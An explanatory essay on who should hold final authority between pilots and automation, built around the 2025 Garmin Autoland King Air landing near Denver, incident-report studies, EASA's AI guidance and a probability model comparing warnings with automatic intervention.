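On 20 December 2025, an emergency system called Garmin Autoland landed a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 near Denver while announcing over the radio that its pilot was incapacitated. Both pilots were in fact conscious and could have taken back control by pressing a button, but chose not to.

Autoland takes over for the rest of the flight, including the landing, whereas Auto GCAS soon returns control to the pilot. Garmin designed Autoland for small aircraft, where there may be nobody else to fly if the pilot collapses.

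### How Autoland takes control

Anyone aboard can start Autoland by pressing a guarded button, and it can also start by itself. The British regulator's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (CAA, 2024) lists three automatic triggers: a long period without pilot input, unstable flight that the autopilot has had to correct for some time, and a loss of cabin pressure.

A loss of cabin pressure first starts Emergency Descent Mode, another Garmin function, which by default turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and takes it down to 15,000 feet. If nobody has switched this mode off by the end of the descent, the software checks whether the pilot responds and activates Autoland if there is no input, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*. The CAA reports a two-minute delay before an automatic activation takes effect, so that a pilot can cancel it.

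Autoland then sets the transponder to the emergency code, broadcasts a mayday call and normally flies straight for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other aircraft. It selects an airport, usually within 200 nautical miles, based on factors such as weather, wind and runway length. After landing, it brakes to a stop on the runway and can shut down the engines.

A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time with the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke. Like Auto GCAS, Autoland therefore has preemption but no control guarantee.

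Autoland cannot detect other aircraft and does not follow controllers' instructions or TCAS advisories. It also won't break off a landing if the runway is blocked. Everyone else therefore has to keep out of its way.

### What the certification assumes

The Air Current, an aviation news service, traces Autoland to the October 1999 crash of a Learjet in South Dakota. The jet lost cabin pressure, and its pilots did not respond to controllers for nearly four hours before it crashed, killing the golfer Payne Stewart and five others.

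Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that Autoland is for a "post-catastrophic" event, because a flight that has lost its crew is unlikely to end well anyway. Regulators therefore accepted a lower standard of reliability than they require of automatic landing systems on airliners, which need two or three sets of critical equipment. Garmin believed that the full requirements would keep the system out of many small aircraft. Neither the company nor the FAA would say which requirements regulators had relaxed.

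This reasoning is sound, but it depends on who is aboard. Suppose, for illustration, that one automatic landing in 100 ended in a crash. Passengers whose only pilot has collapsed should accept that risk, but two healthy pilots in a controllable aircraft should fly it themselves because that would be much safer.

The King Air's FAA-approved flight manual supplement restricts Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an EASA article, also advises against using it when the pilot is fully capable of landing. The FAA was less restrictive in its answer to The Air Current, saying that partially incapacitated pilots may activate the system and that pilots may not use it unless there is an emergency. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes it as a tool for other emergencies too. The approved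 manual is more authoritative than a magazine, and its wording does not cover a loss of cabin pressure when the crew is healthy.

### From Aspen to Denver

The 1984 aircraft had been retrofitted with Autoland in February 2025. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, was repositioning it from Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. Niles's *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)* gives the planned destination as Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

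According to the operator, the cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots immediately put on oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and the pilots left them on. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan, which was already the crew's destination.

AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes a recording of the tower frequency. One automated message reported "pilot incapacitation", placed the aircraft two miles south of the airport and announced a landing in 19 minutes. The tower controller told another pilot that the King Air had no radio. He later cleared it to land on any runway, and the airport closed to other traffic.

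Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot who had just taken off from the same airport, told AIN that he heard one of the King Air's pilots say on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask, that the cabin had lost pressure. Max Trescott, a pilot and podcaster flying nearby, recorded one of the crew saying that they could communicate only on that frequency. Someone else replied, "It's not going to let you switch unless you cancel the Autoland."

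The King Air landed at about 2:20 p.m. and stopped on the runway. Neither pilot needed medical treatment.

### What the operator, Garmin and the authorities said

Buffalo River Aviation said the reports of incapacitation were incorrect and came solely from the automated messages. It said the pilots left the system on because the aircraft was in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and the emergency systems were "all-or-nothing". It added that the pilots had monitored the system and were prepared to take over if it malfunctioned.

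Garmin at first confirmed only that Autoland had been activated and the landing was successful. It then called the event the "first use of Autoland from start-to-finish in an actual emergency" (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*). In June 2026, a spokeswoman said in AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) that the system had performed as expected and that the company was learning from the event. Garmin did not judge the pilots' decision in any of these statements.

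The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that an emergency system "was activated". Its statement did not mention cabin pressure or specify what had activated the system. Autoland may have contributed to the lost communication by restricting the crew to the emergency frequency. The FAA said it was investigating. The NTSB was still deciding whether the event met its criteria for an investigation, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. AIN's June 2026 article mentions no findings from either agency.

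The fullest account of what happened in the cockpit therefore comes from the operator, which has an interest in defending its crew. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its report. Some AvBrief readers doubted that the cabin had lost pressure, but the radio call that Barstad heard supports the operator's account. AIN also reported that the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough to fly without a pressurised cabin, which is weaker evidence for the same account.

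### Control of the flight path and the radio

If the sequence ran as the FAA describes, the software correctly detected the loss of pressure but wrongly treated a lack of input as a sign that the crew could not fly. A lack of input is weaker evidence of incapacitation than the continued dive that Auto GCAS responds to, because an alert pilot who is satisfied with the automation might well leave an emergency descent running when the aircraft needs to descend.

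The crew and Autoland had no authority conflict over the flight path, because the crew did not try to fly the aircraft anywhere else. They had a minor conflict over the radio, because the pilots wanted to change frequency and the system prevented it. To regain control of the radio, the pilots would have had to cancel Autoland and fly the aircraft themselves. The cutout switches on the 737 MAX had a similar drawback.

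Garmin had expected passengers to activate the system. Straub said the company worried that frantic passengers might interfere, so it designed a touchscreen for talking to controllers that would keep passengers' hands away from the flight controls and the disconnect button. It spent less time considering what a conscious pilot might want.

Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy and certification, told The Air Current that automating every task in a function is generally safer because it reduces errors in how people and machines interact, such as mode confusion. This is a good reason not to divide the flying between Autoland and the crew, but a weaker reason to restrict the crew's use of the radio. A "pilot conscious" setting could let the crew use the radio and correct the automated messages while Autoland continued to fly.

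### Cautious judgement or misuse?

AvBrief's *So Who’s Really in Charge Here?* describes opinion as fairly evenly divided. Some thought the crew should have switched Autoland off as soon as their masks were on, while others saw it as a tool for pilots to use at their discretion.

Lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgement before the pilot notices anything wrong. If the masks had failed too, Autoland would already have been taking the aircraft to an airport. Leaving it on also spared the crew from taking over in icing conditions above mountains while still trying to understand the fault. The Air Current compares Autoland to the parachute that Cirrus fits to its light aircraft. Pilots have faced criticism for using the parachute when they might have landed normally, but Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives. Unlike Autoland, the parachute cannot be cancelled once a pilot has deployed it.

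Critics can reply that the crew would still have had Autoland's protection after switching it off. Either pilot could have pressed the button again if they felt unwell, and the automatic triggers would have remained as a backup. The crew could then have told controllers that they were conscious, which might have reduced the disruption. Several pilots commenting on AvBrief's reports objected that the false message had tied up airspace and emergency services.

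A reader commenting on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* also criticised the route. He argued that a pilot could have turned west towards lower ground and descended almost immediately, whereas Autoland stayed at about 18,000 feet for ten minutes while crossing the mountains. If those figures are right, the pilots depended on their masks for longer than necessary.

The decision is easiest to defend in the first few minutes, when the crew knew least about the fault. It is harder to defend after the aircraft had descended low enough for them to breathe without masks, because they then had less reason to fear losing consciousness but were still relying on a system that could not avoid traffic. Their monitoring reduced the risk if they knew what to watch for.

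### Who was responsible

The pilot in command remained legally responsible, because US rules make that person the final authority over the aircraft even when automation is flying it. The operator cited the same regulation, which also lets the pilot in command deviate from any rule as far as an emergency requires. The flight manual limited Autoland to incapacitation, so a crew that was able to fly would have to explain why the emergency required going beyond that limit.

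The Air Current argues that if the landing had gone wrong, people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots, whether or not they had the information they needed to supervise the system. The flight manual supplement describes Autoland only in general terms and doesn't mention that it cannot go around. It was also unclear whether any operator had developed formal training for pilots who might have to monitor Autoland.

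Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for every phase of flight, asks what information and capability people need before they can be held accountable for an aircraft. For Autoland, a reasonable minimum would be to give pilots a clear list of what the system cannot do and a radio they can use without cancelling Autoland.

### One landing among 2,500 aircraft

Garmin (2026) announced in October that more than 2,500 aircraft now have Autoland. The CAA's count for mid-2024 was just over 800. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the system is available on more than 15 models and that nearly 250 aircraft received it as a retrofit. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) counts only one recorded real-world activation.

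That count leaves out a September 2024 event described in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2024). An unknown object struck a Cirrus Vision Jet approaching Austin, Texas, and Autoland activated without a command. According to Phelps, in *Mystery In-Flight Strike Leads To Autoland Activation*, it activated twice within seconds and was cancelled each time, presumably by the pilot. The King Air's flight was therefore the first emergency in which Autoland completed a landing, but not its first activation in service.

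One successful landing is almost no evidence of reliability, because a system that worked only half the time would have had an even chance of the same result. Garmin's flight tests, which began in 2014 and produced the first fully automated landing in early 2016, are better evidence that Autoland can land a working aircraft, but they don't show how often it will succeed in real emergencies, when the aircraft may be damaged or other traffic may be in the way.

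## When the machine should prevail: incident reports, rules and a probability model

Whether the machine or the pilot should have final authority depends on how often each is wrong and how harmful their mistakes are. One accident or successful landing isn't enough to decide this. Surveys and collections of incident reports cover many more events, but they are better evidence of how surprises begin than of who should have had control.

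### Surprises that pilots reported

Airline pilots in the United States can send confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) searched airline crews' 2012 reports for mentions of the autopilot and related systems. Of the 558 reports they found, 234 described the automation surprising the pilots. In 64% of these cases, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially without the crew noticing. More than half of the surprises happened during arrival and approach, when controllers often give new instructions, and only 13% happened in cruise.

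Trippe and Mauro could identify what set off the surprise in 213 cases. The trigger was the pilot's own action in 140 of them (66%) and the automation or another aircraft system in 24%. In most of the 140 cases, the pilot made the mistake while trying to follow a controller's instruction (52%) or deal with an equipment problem (20%). For example, a controller changes the route, the pilot makes an error entering the change into the flight management computer, and the aircraft later turns the wrong way.

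The 66% is therefore a weak argument for giving the machine final authority. In many of the reports, the pilot had programmed the automation incorrectly, and it did what it was programmed to do. If it could have overruled a pilot who then tried to correct the course, it would have kept flying the wrong route.

Pilots often resolved a surprise without switching off all the automation. In the 200 cases where Trippe and Mauro could compare the level of automation before and after the surprise, crews returned to manual flight in 45% and recovered with some automation in 55%. These figures don't show which method works better, because crews may have chosen manual flight in the more difficult cases.

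*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) draws on a survey that asked 200 Dutch airline pilots to describe the last time the automation had surprised them. *Automation surprise*, the original report on the survey by De Boer and Hurts, estimated that each pilot has about three surprises a year. At the respondents' median of 28 flights a month, that is roughly one surprise every 110 flights. About 90% of the surprises did not lead to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude or speed, and only one damaged an aircraft. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 106 did not trust the automation any less afterwards.

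| | US reports from 2012 | Dutch survey |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises described | 234 | 180 |
| Most common cause given | Pilots' actions (66%) | System malfunction (63%) |
| Controllers noticed first or at the same time | 20% | None |

The two studies disagree about the cause, probably because Trippe and Mauro analysed the reports themselves, whereas the Dutch pilots explained their own surprises. De Boer and Dekker think that most of the reported malfunctions were really misunderstandings, because aviation systems are highly reliable. This wasn't checked in the survey, but the questionnaire by Mauro and colleagues makes it plausible. They described five events in which the automation worked as designed. When an aircraft overshot the radio beam leading to the runway, 83% of pilots gave only sound explanations, compared with 21% when it missed altitude restrictions during a programmed descent.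 Pilots did best on problems that also arise when flying by hand.

De Boer and Dekker also conclude that pilots' lack of knowledge causes more surprises than excessive trust in the automation. This is less certain because their 19% for lack of knowledge about aircraft systems is apparently a share of the 180 surprises, while their 12% for excessive trust is a share of the 315 reasons that pilots gave. Pilots mentioned excessive trust 38 times, which is 21% of the surprises, so the two causes may be about equally common.

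### Larger and newer studies

Sharma and Ganuthula (2026), in *Human Factors Associated With Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation*, searched 38,655 ASRS reports from 2012 to 2022 for words such as "startled", "surprised" and "froze", and found them in 6.8% of the reports. Crews had lost control of the aircraft in 7.1% of these reports, compared with 3.0% of the others. Fatigue and high workload were also more common in the reports with these words.

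These results do not show that surprise causes loss of control, because losing control of an aircraft is itself startling. The search also included surprises that did not involve automation. Problems with the human-machine interface were only slightly more common in the reports with these words, at 10.5% against 9.2%.

*Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*, a 2025 MIT thesis by Perez Gago, examined accident and incident investigations from 2000 to 2024. Crews responded appropriately to hydraulic and electrical failures more often than in a study of the 1990s, but responses to instrument, navigation and automatic flight system failures were poor in both periods. Messages from the crew alerting system were associated with better responses to hydraulic and electrical failures, but made little difference for the other failures. This matters when choosing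 between warning a pilot and acting for them, because a warning helps less when the pilot can't work out what the system is doing.

Pilots may also intervene too little. Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade (2022) cite findings from expert groups working with the FAA that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation, may be reluctant to intervene, and continue to confuse autopilot modes.

### Why reports can't settle who should prevail

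Calculating the rate of automation surprises requires the number of surprises and the number of flights that could have had one. ASRS provides neither, because reporting is voluntary and nobody reports an ordinary flight. If reports of automation surprises doubled, the cause might be worse automation, more flying or a campaign to encourage reporting.

The reports are also a biased sample. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly to ASRS, so a pilot has a strong reason to report a deviation that a controller has noticed. This may explain why controllers noticed a fifth of the surprises in the ASRS reports and none of those in the Dutch survey. The survey avoids this incentive but depends on pilots' memory, so it misses any surprises they didn't notice.

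Even a complete set of reports would rarely show what would have happened if the machine had prevailed, because a report describes what the crew did and how the flight ended. To judge the alternative, an investigator would need the aircraft's recorded movements, the exact logic of the automation and a simulation of both. Eurocontrol did this for the Überlingen collision by testing a modified collision-avoidance system on the recorded encounter. A pilot's short account usually lacks the necessary data, and Trippe and Mauro found that reports of suspected equipment faults seldom included what maintenance staff later discovered.

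A better method would be to run the software on ordinary flights without connecting it to the controls and record when it would have intervened. Engineers could then count the interventions it would have made when nothing was wrong, which incident reports almost never include.

### Final authority and its limits

Charles Billings, a physician and NASA researcher who helped to set up ASRS, argued that the human should keep final authority. In his account of human-centred automation, pilots are responsible for the safety of the flight, so they must be in command. To command, they must be involved and informed, and the automation must be predictable enough for them to monitor. Billings also wanted the automation to monitor the pilots, since people make mistakes. Automated warnings fit these principles more easily than automation that takes control without the pilot's instruction.

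In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) accept the aim of human-centred automation but not the claim that the human must always be in command. In one of their driving examples, the car ahead brakes sharply and a distracted driver doesn't react. In the other, a driver is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming from behind. They question whether a machine that detects the danger should do nothing because the driver hasn't given it an order. They argue that it may be unwise to blame people for an accident they had no time to prevent just because they had full authority.

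Billings bases authority on responsibility, while Inagaki and Sheridan give more weight to who can act in time. Their positions are closer when the takeover is brief and the person can cancel it, but they still disagree about whether the machine needs the person's agreement before taking over.

Airliner manufacturers face a related choice about how to limit the pilot's commands. On Airbus airliners with electronic flight controls, the computers normally enforce hard limits, which stop the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. The argument for them is that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull all the way back at once without worrying about stalling or breaking the aircraft.

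Boeing's 777 has soft limits. If the bank angle exceeds 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can overcome the resistance with more force. The argument for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency, so a pilot should be able to use the aircraft's full physical capability.

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific after an engine problem. The crew pulled out at about 5 g, which damaged the wings and tail, and landed safely in San Francisco. If a computer had limited them to 2.5 g, they would have needed more height to recover. But a computer that limited the bank might have prevented the dive, so the case supports both pilot and computer authority.

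The strongest objection to hard limits is that they can act on bad data. On Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829, the stall protection pushed the nose down because of false readings, and the pilots couldn't override it simply by pulling back on the stick. Soft limits have the opposite weakness, since a frightened or confused pilot can override a correct one.

### What the rules require

Section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations, which the operator of the Autoland King Air cited, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. The rule doesn't specify how the controls must work, so a hard limit that the pilot can't exceed can be legal. The design rules for airliners deal with part of the problem. They require a quick way to disengage the autopilot, and the autopilot must not create a hazard when the crew applies force to override it. An autopilot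 that kept trimming against the pilots, as at Nagoya, would violate the second requirement.

Road law has a similar principle. Inagaki and Sheridan cite the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicle under control in all circumstances. They point out that if this means the human must always be in control, automatic emergency braking would not be allowed.

The European aviation regulator EASA is developing guidance for systems that use machine learning. Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval, whereas Mercier and colleagues define it in terms of the right to control a resource. The concept paper sorts systems by how much authority the human keeps.

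| Level | What the system does | Human's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the human to choose an action | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions, with the human directing its decisions | Full |
| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions under human supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human who can step in when alerted | Limited |
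| 3B | Decides and acts with no human involved | Not applicable |

At levels 2A and 2B, the human must be able to override the system at any time, which in Mercier and colleagues' terms gives the human preemption. The human also has a control guarantee only if the software can't take the task back afterwards, as MCAS could.

EASA also says that the human and the system may each perform a given task, but never at the same time. This would rule out two agents using the same control in opposite ways, but it doesn't prevent every conflict. In EASA's example, the system manages the speed during a descent while the pilot manages the pitch. Lowering the nose makes the aircraft accelerate, so if the pilot lowers it too far, the system may be unable to hold the speed even with the engines at idle. That would be a physical conflict, although neither agent has touched the other's controls.

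The scheme covers only systems that include machine learning, so it would not apply to conventional software such as Auto GCAS. EASA also plans to initially exclude supervised machine learning from components that need either of the two highest levels of development assurance, which aviation reserves for functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

As of late 2026, much of this framework is still guidance or proposed text. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds level 3, where the human may be remote or absent. The consultation closed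 on 12 August.

In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The human needs a workable role, including training, alerts and a way to override the system and recover. EASA recommends that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. That test would have been useful for examining Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

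### Warning a driver or braking for them

Rules can assign final authority, but they don't show when a takeover by the machine would make an accident less likely. Inagaki and Sheridan use a simple probability model to compare having the machine warn the human with having it act on its own. Their first case is a distracted driver who hasn't braked.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U, S | The situation really is unsafe, or safe |
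| "U", "S" | The computer judges it to be unsafe, or safe |
| A, NA | The driver is taking the necessary action, or is not |
| "A", "NA" | The computer judges that the driver is acting, or is not |
| IA | The driver initiates the action after a warning |

P(X|Y) means the probability of X if Y is true. So P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer recognises an unsafe situation, and P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it recognises the driver's failure to act.

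The computer intervenes only if it judges both that the situation is unsafe and that the driver isn't acting. If its errors in the two judgements are independent, the probability that it correctly intervenes is the product of the two probabilities. A warning prevents the accident only if the driver also responds to it:

P(prevented by warning) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

If the computer brakes by itself, the last factor disappears:

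P(prevented by action) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Inagaki and Sheridan give these formulas without numbers. Suppose the computer makes each judgement correctly 99% of the time and the driver responds to 80% of warnings. The warning then prevents 78% of the accidents (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.8), and automatic braking prevents 98% (0.99 × 0.99).

Acting can never do worse than warning in this comparison, because removing a factor of at most 1 can't reduce the product. This assumes that the machine's action always works. If it works with probability q, and the driver's response always works, acting prevents more accidents only if q is greater than P(IA|warning). For a car about to hit the one in front, braking is nearly always right, so q is high. In the air, the machine may have to choose between climbing, turning and landing, and its choice may depend on a faulty sensor.

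### How often the machine would be wrong

The formulas so far cover only situations that really are unsafe. The machine can also intervene when the situation is safe and the driver has no reason to brake. Inagaki and Sheridan give the probability of this as

P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA).

It is the same for a warning and for automatic braking, but the consequences of an error differ. A false warning annoys the driver and weakens trust in the system, while braking on a clear road may cause a rear-end collision.

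The number of such mistakes depends on how rare danger is. In a hypothetical 10 million moments when the driver isn't braking, one moment in 100,000 is unsafe, and the computer wrongly judges one safe moment in 1,000 to be unsafe. The other probabilities stay at 0.99.

| | Unsafe moments | Safe moments |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Computer intervenes | 98 | About 9,900 |

About 99% of the interventions are wrong, even though the computer classifies 99.9% of safe moments correctly. To make as many correct interventions as wrong ones, it would need a false-detection rate of about one in 100,000.

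Even that might be too many. If each moment lasts one second, 10 million moments are about 2,800 hours of driving. At a false-detection rate of one in 1,000, the car would brake for no reason three or four times an hour, and at one in 100,000, about once every 28 hours. Most drivers would find even the lower rate unacceptable. Real emergencies in which the driver fails to react are also much rarer than that, so a real system would need a far lower false-detection rate to reach the same balance.

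Inagaki and Sheridan suggest reducing false detections by letting the computer wait as long as possible before it decides. A later warning leaves the driver less time to react, but a system that acts automatically can wait until almost the last moment, as Auto GCAS does. Assuming the same false-detection rate for warnings and automatic actions can therefore make automatic action look worse than it is.

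### When acting is worth the false interventions

Whether acting is better overall depends on how bad the mistakes are. Extending the model to include this requires three more quantities. H is the harm of the accident, C_a is the harm of a false automatic intervention, and C_w is the harm of a false warning. Short names for the probabilities make the result easier to read:

- u is the probability that a moment is unsafe and the driver isn't acting.
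- s is the probability that it is safe and the driver isn't acting.
- d = P("U"|U), n = P("NA"|NA), f = P("U"|S) and r = P(IA|warning).

Per moment, acting instead of warning prevents an additional u × d × n × (1 − r) accidents. It also turns s × f × n false warnings into false interventions. Acting is better if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it adds:

u d n (1 − r) H > s f n (C_a − C_w)

The factor n cancels. If a false intervention does more harm than a false warning, the condition becomes

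H / (C_a − C_w) > s f / [u d (1 − r)].

The left side is how many times worse an accident is than the extra harm of a false intervention. The table gives the value this ratio must exceed when one moment in 100,000 is unsafe and d = 0.99.

| Share of warnings that work (r) | False detections: 1 in 1,000 | False detections: 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 202 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 505 | 5 |
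| 0.95 | 2,020 | 20 |

Suppose one false braking in 100 causes a crash as bad as the one the system is meant to prevent, and a false warning does no harm. An accident is then 100 times as bad as an average false braking. With one false detection in 1,000, warning is better in every row, though only slightly if warnings never work, but with one in 100,000, acting is better in every row.

The top row represents an unconscious pilot, for whom a warning is useless. The other rows are harder to match to situations in a cockpit. For example, pilots often fly collision-avoidance advisories incorrectly, but even a weak response can help. The value of r can also change over time, because people who hear many false warnings may stop responding to them.

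The condition leaves out cases in which the driver is already braking and the computer does not detect it. Inagaki and Sheridan consider this a minor problem for cars, where braking is easy to detect and the automatic system would only make the car brake a little harder. A pilot, however, might be avoiding danger differently from the machine, for instance by turning while the machine climbs. The machine's intervention could then make matters worse, and the condition would need another term for that harm.

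### Are the errors independent?

Multiplying P("U"|U) by P("NA"|NA) is correct only if the computer's two kinds of error are independent. A single fault, such as a loss of power, could affect both judgements. This hardly matters for the main result, because if each judgement is correct 99% of the time, both are correct between 98% and 99% of the time however the errors are related, and 98.01% of the time if they are independent.

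The independence assumption matters much more when a false intervention requires two errors, as in Inagaki and Sheridan's second case, the lane change. The computer first judges whether the driver is about to change lanes, then whether the next lane is safe. If the driver has no such plan and the lane is clear, the computer intervenes only if it gets both judgements wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan assume the two errors are independent and therefore consider the probability of both negligible. If each error has a probability of one in 1,000, independent errors occur together once in a million cases. But if the same fault always causes both, they occur together once in 1,000 cases.

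Errors can also cluster in time. The calculation of false interventions gives an average rate, but a faulty sensor doesn't spread its errors evenly over thousands of flights. A sensor may work for years and then be wrong continuously, as one was on Lion Air 610. The average rate can therefore be low even if, on one flight, the machine keeps intervening wrongly until someone stops it.

The fault that causes the machine to err may also set off other false alarms that make it harder for the pilots to correct the machine, as happened to the Lion Air crew. This added difficulty increases C_a in the extended model, so a designer who estimates C_a by testing the intervention alone, as Boeing did with MCAS, will underestimate it.

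### Help is more welcome than a veto

The lane change also introduces a choice between hard and soft protection. With hard protection, the computer ignores the driver's steering for a while. With soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by using more force. If BO means that the driver breaks off the lane change, the probabilities of preventing a collision are:

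- hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)
- soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)
- warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

Hard protection prevents the most collisions when the computer is right. When it is wrong, a driver under hard protection misses a safe chance to change lanes, while one under soft protection can still steer against the resistance. Soft protection works better than a warning only if drivers are more likely to stop changing lanes when the wheel stiffens than when they hear an alarm, and the model gives no numbers for this.

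Inagaki and Sheridan report driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai published in 2007 and 2008. Automatic action prevented accidents more effectively than warnings, because drivers sometimes ignored the warnings. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept a computer that blocked their lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does something they couldn't do or forgot to do, but resist one that stops them from acting as they want.

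They present this as a conjecture, and the two cases also differ in other ways. A driver can see that the car ahead has braked but may not have seen the car coming from behind, so the computer's reason for blocking the lane change is less obvious. An explanation might reduce the resistance, as players' preferences in Natarajan and colleagues' frozen-lake game suggest. The simulated computers in the driving experiments never made a mistake. Drivers might become less willing to accept automatic braking after it stopped them on an empty road.

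Inagaki and Sheridan propose soft protection as a compromise in which the machine can start an intervention and the driver can take back control. They think it might also help with false automatic braking. It suits cases where the machine may be wrong and the person is alert enough to notice. It also works for an unconscious pilot, who won't resist. But it gives little protection when a person has firmly decided on the wrong action. The instructor on the Tupolev at Überlingen had already chosen to descend, and he would probably have overridden soft protection.
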